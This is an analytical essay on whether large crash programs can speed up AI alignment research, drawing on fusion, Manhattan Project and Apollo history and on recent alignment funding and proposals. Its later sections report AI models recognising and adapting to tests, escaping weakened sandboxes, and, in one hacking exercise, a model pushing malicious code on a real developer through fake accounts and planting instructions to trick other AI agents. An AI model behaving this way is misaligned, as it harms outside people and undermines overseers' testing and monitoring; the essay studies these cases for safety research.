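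The Department of Energy had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). President Carter was more hopeful. His *Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980) reported "considerable confidence" that researchers could achieve a controlled fusion reaction.

Congress had set a goal for spending but still had to vote the money each year. GAO's *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) compares the plan with what followed:

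| Fiscal year | Budget the act envisioned | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $394 million (starting point) | $394 million |
| 1982 | $493 million | $451 million |
| 1983 | $616 million | $466 million |

By 1983 the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant, and planned a single reactor of intermediate size instead. Nobody had yet shown that fusion was scientifically feasible. Researchers had reached about 80 million of the 100 million degrees Celsius they needed, but they had not held enough fuel together for long enough at that temperature.

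The act can't settle whether fusion was short of money or knowledge, because the government never spent the money to try the plan. People who think it was short of money can point to that fact, and those who think it was short of knowledge can point out that the field had not passed its most basic test when Congress set the dates.

As of August 2026, only the National Ignition Facility in California had produced net fusion energy, meaning more energy than it takes to heat the fuel, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. The government built the facility mainly for weapons research, and its lasers draw far more electricity than the reaction releases. Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company that expects its machine, SPARC, which uses magnets instead of lasers, to be next. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion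 Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, reported that the chief executive called SPARC "about 80% complete" and that experts disagreed about when fusion power might be commercial.

SPARC's magnets use a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. Physicists discovered this kind of superconductor only in 1986, so Congress could not have planned on it in 1980. A fully funded program might still have succeeded by building a much larger machine with older magnets, or it might have spent the money and stalled.

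### Tracing inventions backwards

In the 1960s two groups tried to learn from history more systematically by tracing successful technologies back to the research behind them. The US Department of Defense ran the first study, Project Hindsight. Its teams examined 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris missile, and identified about 700 advances that had made these systems better than their predecessors. They classed 91 percent of the advances as technology and 9 percent as science. Only about 0.3 percent of all the advances came from basic research with no practical aim.

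Many scientists were alarmed, and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study of its own. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. It covered five inventions, including the videotape recorder, the electron microscope and the birth control pill. TRACES classified roughly 70 percent of about 340 key events as research with no particular use in view, 20 percent as research aimed at a practical goal, and 10 percent as development.

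Each study found that the kind of research its sponsor funded was the important kind. The teams' methods were enough to produce these opposite answers, so the results don't show that either team cheated. Hindsight looked back about 20 years, and TRACES looked back 50 or more. Hindsight also counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so it left out anything that both generations relied on, such as Newton's mechanics. The teams studied different kinds of technology, and both counted a major discovery and a modest improvement as one event each.

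A count of the research behind a COVID-19 vaccine would show the same split. A team that started its count in January 2020 would find almost only directed work. If it started in 1960, it would also find the discovery of mRNA and decades of immunology by people who weren't thinking about coronaviruses.

Both studies are therefore compatible with the idea that a directed program works best after most of the basic research is done. The TRACES team estimated that about 90 percent of the undirected research was complete ten years before each invention appeared. But that percentage can be calculated only after the invention exists, so a planner couldn't have used it to judge whether a field was ready. Neither team studied technologies that failed, so they couldn't estimate how often fields with the same kind of history had produced no successful technology.

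### The limits of ten cases

The table includes failures, but it covers only ten programs, all of them famous and well documented. It omits obscure ones, such as a program that quietly produced a better torpedo or one that a ministry closed after a year. An article in Issues in Science and Technology goes further and argues that moonshots are unique events that don't form a class, so historians should imagine a separate alternative for each. For Apollo, that means working out what American science would have looked like without it, which the article calls a daunting task.

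The closest thing to a natural experiment is the Second World War, when all five major powers tried to build an atomic bomb (Ord 2022). They started with much the same physics, but only the United States finished before the war ended. This suggests that a country also needs industry and money to use a field's knowledge. Ord warns that later technologies may develop quite differently, since the world is no longer on the brink of total war.

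Whether a program counts as a success depends on who defines success. Supporters of the cancer virus program can point to the discovery of cancer genes, and the Human Brain Project left a useful atlas. The AEC said that research for the nuclear aircraft had helped the space program, but that the size of the benefit was impossible to calculate. If by-products counted as success, most of the failures in the table would become successes, and the signals would no longer distinguish between the two. Judging programs by their original goals avoids this problem, but it is harsh on programs whose backers promised too much to get funding.

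Urgency could also explain some of the results. The four successes were under pressure from a war, a race to the Moon, a pandemic and a private rival. But urgency was not enough for the nuclear aircraft, which was part of the Cold War, or for HIV, which was killing millions of people. Urgency can also lead programs to neglect important work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, haste and secrecy meant that officials explored the atomic bomb's long-term consequences only in a rudimentary way. A program meant to make a technology safe would have to study those consequences more thoroughly.

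### Is the Manhattan Project the wrong comparison for AI?

Some critics think the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI policy. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. A president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the harm directly, while the head of an AI company releases a general tool that other people may later misuse. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers. Lawfare objects to the idea of a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage just by existing, and expects advanced AI to be useful across much of the economy.

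These objections mainly concern AI as a weapon and racing to build it, and are much less relevant to whether money can speed up AI safety research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, finds that nuclear history can inform policy even though the two technologies differ greatly. That seems right for narrow questions, such as whether the builders had a way to test their work.

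In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that people facing an uncertain future choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings. Calls for a new Manhattan Project fit this pattern because they start from a program that worked. But the AEC, which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants after the war, later spent about $508 million on the nuclear airplane.

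## What do proposals for a large alignment project ask for?

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" can mean different things. Some want much more research on the AI systems that companies build. Others want the project to build more powerful systems itself, so that researchers can study them first. If a project that only does safety research fails, it wastes money and perhaps the time of people who could have found a better idea, but a project that also builds more powerful systems could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

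### Early calls for a larger effort

Eight months before ChatGPT came out, *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (Chris van Merwijk, 2022) described a scenario in which leading AI scientists recognize the danger only when some company is within months or years of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dozens of them then join a project to build safe AGI, with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

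Van Merwijk described this project without recommending it. He thought it would fail under 2022 conditions because scientists did not agree on what the problem was and had no roadmap. He doubted that even 40 well-funded top scientists could solve alignment in a few years. A commenter pointed out that the atomic bomb's builders had, roughly speaking, lacked only two numbers: how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast they could separate it. They could divide the first by the second to find how long the job would take.

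In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI later that year, was more hopeful. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning as a whole. He wanted billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as Operation Warp Speed or the Moon landing, staffed by the best machine-learning researchers in the world. He argued that the lack of progress so far did not show that alignment was intractable, because an effort that small could not have built GPT-4 either. He did not say who should run these efforts or how.

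One reader replied that nobody had shown that alignment could be solved. He worried that talk of a solution would encourage companies to go faster, while the public assumed that clever people were handling the problem.

Other forum writers imagined an institute of thousands of alignment researchers, and special schools to train them. Critics doubted that anyone could create a productive research culture from the top down. One preferred CERN to the Manhattan Project as a model because it is more recent and not military. He also thought the Manhattan Project's geniuses got too much credit, given how many others worked on it.

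### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that the system was aligned, and then use a lot of computing power to scale up its work.

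OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI kept buying more. If its total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of it.

The team did publish some research, including an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The strong model often did better than its supervisor but did not reach its full ability.

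Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent.

Superalignment, like the American fusion program of 1980, had a timetable but not the resources to meet it, so we can't tell from its end whether alignment was ready for a crash program. The team's experience does show a problem with putting such a program inside an AI company. The team needed the same chips as the people building products, and the company's leaders decided who got them.

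### Grants for many separate teams

Most of the money for alignment outside AI companies goes to separate teams that choose their own approaches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund began with just over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025), and new partners had brought it to £27 million by the time the institute announced its first 60 grants (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). People who ran the fund have since put it at £30 million, or about $40 million. UK AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes among the backers.

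Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, spends far more. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

The funder has also sped up its decisions. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first talking to him about an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

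In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organizations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization, and $20 million to more than $200 million to set up or expand a large one. *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", so the funder offers a bounty for referrals of successful founders. Coefficient Giving has published a list of ideas but will consider others. Many of the organizations may do something other than alignment research, since its models include accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance.

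Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind warns founders that they will get little feedback on whether their work is succeeding and that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions. Such a field would score badly on having an agreed goal with a trustworthy test. Backing many founders with different ideas is a sensible response because nobody has to decide in advance which assumptions are right.

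### Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is the closest to a large project devoted to alignment alone. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the chief scientist of the UK AISI. The other founders come from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI systems. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, about the size of the group that van Merwijk doubted could solve the problem.

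Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want good reasons to expect that its behavior in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control. They don't know of any single approach that is highly likely to provide these reasons, so, as Resolution explains, they will pursue a portfolio of theoretical and experimental approaches, all of which could fail, hoping that at least one succeeds. They also plan to automate much of the work, and they think theory will help them tell real progress from false progress.

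One of the approaches is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess answers too difficult to check directly. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy in such a debate, but the proof would be useless if training never led the systems to that strategy. Learning theory, the specialty of Timaeus, studies what training leads to. The founders expect many partial results to fill one another's gaps in this way, which is their main reason for starting one large organization. If separate groups exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would exchange ideas only six times before then.

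This is a good argument for putting the teams together, and the combined uranium plants at Oak Ridge are a precedent. But teams that share ideas every day may also adopt the same assumptions. Resolution tries to prevent this with a "federated structure", in which a handful of research directors report to Irving but have substantial freedom over their direction, hiring and team culture.

Even so, several of the approaches depend on the same premise, that researchers can learn a good deal about real systems from guarantees proved under simplifying assumptions about training. Resolution aims to prove guarantees of this sort, rather than guarantees for neural networks, which are what companies actually build. It then aims to move real training as close to those assumptions as possible. If the premise is wrong, every approach that relies on it will fail.

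Coefficient Giving is paying for all of this at first. Its $160 million grant is its largest ever for AI safety and took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Resolution plans no large training runs, so it won't build more powerful models.

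Resolution chose not to join an AI company, although joining one would have given it easier access to the best models. Its founders think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current systems tends to crowd out other research. They also want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles. Evidence that alignment is very hard would therefore count as a useful result.

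The founders admit that the field lacks experienced researchers and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Admiral Eccles described the same problem in emergency weapons programs, though a staff of 80 would do far less damage than a staff of thousands.

### Projects that would build more powerful models

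The best-known proposal for a government project is economist Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He wanted officials to make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. Companies could do low-risk work freely, would need audits for medium-risk work, and could do the riskiest training only in government data centers cut off from outside networks. Outside researchers could study the insides of large models, and the government would train models for its own use.

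Hammond also wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could then afford. He chose the Manhattan Project as his comparison because its leaders had tried to master the atomic bomb, not to delay it. Training GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million, so he thought researchers with several billion dollars could see what was coming years ahead of the market. They could also deliberately train models to misbehave, which he considered too dangerous for a private company.

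He accepted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident. He argued that if alignment was as hard as the pessimists thought, either people were doomed anyway or the project would find solid evidence for shutting AI development down. This ignores that the project itself could cause a disaster that people would otherwise have had time to prevent. His plan also needs the government to be years ahead of the companies. Several billion dollars might have bought that lead in 2023, but the companies' own spending has since grown enormously.

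The government might also be unable to contain what it built. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control even before its training was finished. Someone could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. She cites a RAND report's finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights, which is one of the better arguments for a government project. A data center cut off from outside networks would be safer than an ordinary one. AI systems have already done serious damage when they could reach other computers. In 2026 Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate a case in which, over several days, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

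Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the United States could make AGI development safer if it put that work under one government project, but she takes no position on whether it should. Her first priority is to assess how hard alignment is. Leaders would track problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. If fixes for these problems kept working as models grew, that would suggest alignment was easier than feared. A separate team would pursue each research agenda, because nobody knows which will succeed.

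A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve each new stage of training. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and leaders would have to keep open the option of dropping the goal of building AGI quickly.

A project founded to win a race would find it hard to use that option. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany's defeat. The board might do better if Congress gave it real authority and its members' careers didn't depend on the project, but it would still be asking a government to stop when the government believed a rival was catching up.

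No government has started such a project. In October 2026, President Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including the difficulty of controlling models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). The Genesis Mission, which American officials have compared to the Manhattan Project, has more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Huxiu, *美国正式启动创世纪计划*, 2026). It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering in ten years, not to solve alignment.

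The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite of a centralized race. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies slowly build more powerful systems, with superintelligence delayed until 2040. The delay would give alignment researchers more time, which matters most if much of their work has to be done in sequence.

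### How the budgets compare

The amounts below cover different periods and are not all adjusted for inflation, so only the large differences mean much.

| Program or spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project | $40 million |
| Resolution's first grant | $160 million |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, expected for 2026 | Over $1 billion |
| Human Genome Project, American share | $2.7 billion |
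| Operation Warp Speed, vaccines | Nearly $20 billion |
| Manhattan Project | $24 billion in 2023 dollars, by Hammond's figure |
| Apollo | $309 billion in 2025 dollars |
| Capital investment by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | $400 billion |

Hammond's figure for the cost of the Manhattan Project is probably low, since adjusting the cost for consumer price inflation gives more than $30 billion. Even by his figure, the project cost 150 times the amount of Resolution's grant.

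The Manhattan Project spent only about 8 percent of its money on research and development, or roughly $2 billion over several years by Hammond's figure. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than half that amount to AI safety in 2026 alone. Some of its money pays for security and training, and no central office directs the work. Still, if alignment mainly needs researchers rather than factories, funding for the field is no longer tiny by the standards of past programs.

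It is tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. The $400 billion in the table includes warehouses and ordinary computing services, but much of it paid for AI data centers. If only a tenth of the $400 billion went toward more capable AI, that would still be about 40 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The comparison shows how fast the companies can move, but not how much alignment research would cost, because nobody knows whether spending on alignment has to grow with spending on capabilities.

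Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. AI safety would get only part of that. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen also suspects that many of the field's funders hold much of their wealth in AI, so a fall in AI companies' value could cut off a large alignment project halfway through. One of the people Chen consulted thought this might matter less than it seems, because the money may be less valuable if AI has stalled.

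### Which of these are crash programs?

Most of the proposals lack the size, the central direction or the definite goal of a crash program.

| Proposal | Goal | Who would control it | Builds more powerful models? | Crash program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Merwijk's scenario, 2022 | Build aligned AGI first | One project | Yes | Yes, but to build AGI |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023 | Align superhuman AI | Not specified | Not specified | Large enough, but has no plan |
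| Hammond, 2023 | Several, from safety rules to advanced models | US government | Yes | Nearly, but has no finish line |
| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Align superintelligence in four years | OpenAI | No, though OpenAI did | Only on paper |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Speed up alignment research | Separate grantees | No | No |
| Centralized AGI project, 2025 | Build AGI before rivals, if that is safe | US government | Yes | Yes, but to build AGI |
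| Resolution, 2026 | More confidence in alignment before superintelligence | One nonprofit with independent directors | No | Not yet |
| Project Tailwind, 2026 | New AI safety organizations | Their founders | Not its purpose | No |
| AI 2040 | Delay superintelligence | Many companies under a treaty | Yes, slowly | No |

The two proposals that clearly qualify call for crash programs to build AGI, with alignment as one part of the work. The programs' leaders could announce success when the system worked, even if they were still unsure whether it was safe. That incentive is dangerous because it is much easier to see what an AI system can do than what it will do when nobody can stop it.

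Resolution already runs parallel paths and has one leader. Its founders originally aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million. If the early work achieves "successful exploration of many parallel research investigations", they want to raise at least ten times as much, which would make it a billion-dollar project. An outsider would find that condition much harder to check than the genome project's 50 cents a base.

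## Is alignment research short of ideas or short of resources?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks money can't easily help. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that funders could not pay geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work. He argued that the newcomers would not know where the real difficulties lay, and that neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. He had a little more hope for large prizes awarded after someone had done good work. He guessed that with a textbook from a century in the future, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If he is right, the field mostly lacks ideas, and would need fairly little engineering once it had them.

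Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is less certain. In 2023 he drew a scale of how difficult AI safety might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) He did not pick a point on the scale, and said he was most confident that people were very uncertain.

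A crash program would help most in the middle of Olah's line. Inventors improved the steam engine for decades before physicists explained heat, and customers paid for the improvements. AI companies would probably solve a problem like that in the ordinary course of business. Near the P versus NP end, most of the extra staff would be waiting for an idea. But the line treats difficulty as a single quantity. Apollo needed an enormous amount of work and few new ideas, while Yudkowsky's version of alignment needs the reverse.

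Some company researchers are more hopeful. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, titled a January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. His colleague Evan Hubinger used Olah's scale of difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger judged current models fairly well aligned and placed the removal of easily detected misbehavior near the steam engine. But he thought the whole problem could still be as hard as Apollo, because developers had barely encountered the hardest parts, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors.

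Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he had argued about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected good behavior to carry over as models grew. Irving expected that to stop somewhere around human ability, because no training data comes from beyond that level. He suspects that people who trust models to generalize well are the ones who stay at the companies. Years of better models have not settled the disagreement, but the six readiness signals divide it into smaller questions.

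### Can anyone say what success would be?

Some philosophers doubt that alignment is something a program could finish. Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, list five assumptions behind talk of "solving" it: that a system is either aligned or not, that alignment is a natural category and not a convenient label, that the problem is mainly technical, that people can realistically solve it, and that researchers have a clear way to measure it. They think each may be false, and they worry that the framing will lead societies to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

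Dung argues in a separate manuscript, *Values in science and AI alignment research*, that even the experimental side of the field depends heavily on value judgments, and that researchers handle these badly. Measuring whether a model is "helpful" or "harmless" already involves a value judgment, whereas engineers at Oak Ridge could measure the purity of uranium without agreeing on what they valued.

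The computer scientist Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He first argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people want different things, their values change, and AI systems may help to change them. He also warns against deciding what people intended only after seeing the result. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 and delighted its developers. If transformers later did great harm, someone judging by consequences could call the original system misaligned, and almost any bad outcome would then count as a failure of alignment.

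Großmann next claims that nobody can guarantee alignment, even to a fixed target. He cites proofs that no general procedure can check every sufficiently powerful program for a property such as harmlessness. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Finally, he argues that well-behaved systems can form badly behaved groups. In one experiment he describes, researchers built organizations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. The organizations met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics.

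The proofs concern the worst case over all programs, so they don't rule out verifying a particular system. Großmann accepts that this may be possible for systems built for narrow tasks, and engineers already write some safety-critical software in restricted ways so that they can check it. But nobody knows how to do the same for a large neural network.

Others answer the argument about values. Großmann himself cites Gabriel and Keeling, who would align AI with principles produced by a fair process, without first finding the correct values. He replies that someone then has to define a fair process. The forum essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* also objects to treating people and AI as fixed systems. One reader defended a narrower meaning of "alignment" that excludes the question of whom the AI should obey, but called this meaning "technical (but arguably useless)".

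A crash program doesn't need a perfect or final solution. The COVID-19 vaccines met their goal without stopping every infection. Planners of an alignment program could set a similarly limited goal: an AI system that accepts correction and does not deceive its operators, whatever else it values. That would answer much of the complaint about conflicting values, but planners would still need a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

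### When the model suspects a test

Unlike ordinary AI researchers, who have to show that a system can do something, alignment researchers have to show that it won't. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. Even by ordinary statistics, it takes a lot of testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million, about 3 million.

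Those figures also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of the institute's test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for the narrower case in which awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. According to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models.

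Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it suspects nothing. The tests will show a failure rate of only 2 percent. The true effect of awareness may be much smaller than in this example, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

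Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that models generally held back from attacking when they suspected their alignment was being tested. But a model may attack targets because it believes they are simulated, and an earlier model, Mythos 5, did this to real people. The investigators therefore recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence, even if the model says none of it is real.

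Monitoring could replace some of this testing, because a monitor watches the system during actual use. Monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes out while it works. A UK AISI technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Outside checks on the research are also rare. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny, but money could relieve the shortage it suggests, since funders can pay a second laboratory to repeat an experiment.

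### Why did Mythos 5 attack a stranger?

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual safeguards, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants.

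These incidents are the best recent test of whether researchers understand cause and effect. One obvious explanation is that the model mistook the developer for part of the exercise. During long tasks, software replaces the record of the model's past work with a summary. To test the explanation, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the developer was real and uninvolved, and let the model continue on a simulated internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the developer.

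After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When the investigators added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, it obeyed in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do real harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question.

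So correcting the model's stated view of the facts was not enough to correct its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. A crash program with legal authority could get that information without any new ideas.

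Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which a misconfigured test let Claude models break into outside systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into believing that its approach is acceptable, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents released with earlier models but did not foresee where they would appear.

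Anthropic was much better at searching for incidents than at predicting them, and searching on this scale is a good use of a large budget. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and that a wider scan of roughly 481 million found no others as serious.

### Setting aside the full explanation

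Researchers might predict such behavior better if they could read a neural network the way a programmer reads code. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at roughly that, trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behavior.

Anthropic's interpretability team has now shifted its effort toward work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that a complete account of how models work has proved difficult and that there is more urgent work to do. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but the team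 does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defense.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When two leading groups step back from the same goal, a funder should hesitate before building a crash program around it. Their decisions don't prove the goal is unachievable, because a team with incidents to investigate has good reason to postpone slow work even if it is going well.

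Some newer results are encouraging. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons, the small units of a network, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one test, it removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

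### What works on today's models

Alignment has a working core of a kind. Developers have people or other AI systems judge which of a model's answers are better, then train the model toward the preferred ones. Some also train it to follow written principles. More than a billion people use the resulting systems, which do roughly what users want for most everyday requests.

Recent models have also improved on some of the worst behavior. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and tested whether they would use files or passwords from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyze.

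Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why bad behavior fell thirteenfold in testing, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The drop could reflect better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may account for part of it, which leaves room for a real improvement. Nobody can yet say how much of the drop would persist outside a test.

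It is also unclear whether the same training would work on a superintelligence. Irving worries most that developers train models on tasks where people can still recognize a good result. He compares this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a stronger one. A system trained to satisfy human judges could likewise learn to exploit their mistakes.

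Irving saw a smaller failure at DeepMind around 2022. His team had trained a model to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but after they taught it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalize better. Irving partly agreed, but he did not want to depend on that.

One hopeful finding is that a model's traits come in clusters. A model trained to write insecure code also began to admire dictators, and OpenAI has reported that training on good behavior can generalize in the same way. If researchers learned how to preserve a good cluster as a model grew, they might have a method that scales. Irving considers this potentially good news but poorly understood. He also said that no current method definitely works at scale, though he thinks the companies' mixture of approaches could succeed.

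### Fixes that interfere with one another

The leading companies already have something like a shared task list. Irving says they all plan to give models a good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch everything closely. They differ on the details. Anthropic relies mostly on explaining good character, with a handful of firm rules, while OpenAI writes many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Resolution's list is broader, ranging from the mathematics of learning to philosophy.

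People can do much of this work in parallel, like the pea shellers in Polanyi's example. One team can build sandboxes while another writes tests and a third tries different kinds of character training. But some of the results don't fit together afterwards. Researchers at UK AISI found that training a model to behave consistently could accidentally make its written reasoning, which monitors depend on, less open. A gentler form of training avoided the problem. A central office could catch conflicts like this early if it knew what to look for.

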